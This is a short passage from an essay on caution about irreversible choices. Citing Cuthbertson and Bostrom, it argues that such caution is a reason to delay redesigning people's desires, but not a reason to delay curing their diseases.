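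That argument assumes that people will eventually settle the question, though philosophers have been arguing about hedonism for over two thousand years. It also assumes that leaving room keeps both options open. Cuthbertson quotes Bostrom's advice to ask which trajectory is best rather than which final state, and a trajectory that began with relief from pain and hunger would leave most of these questions for later. But death is irreversible too, and someone who dies while waiting for treatment gains nothing from the preserved options. Caution about irreversible choices is therefore a reason to delay redesigning people's desires or running their lives for them, but not to delay curing their diseases.
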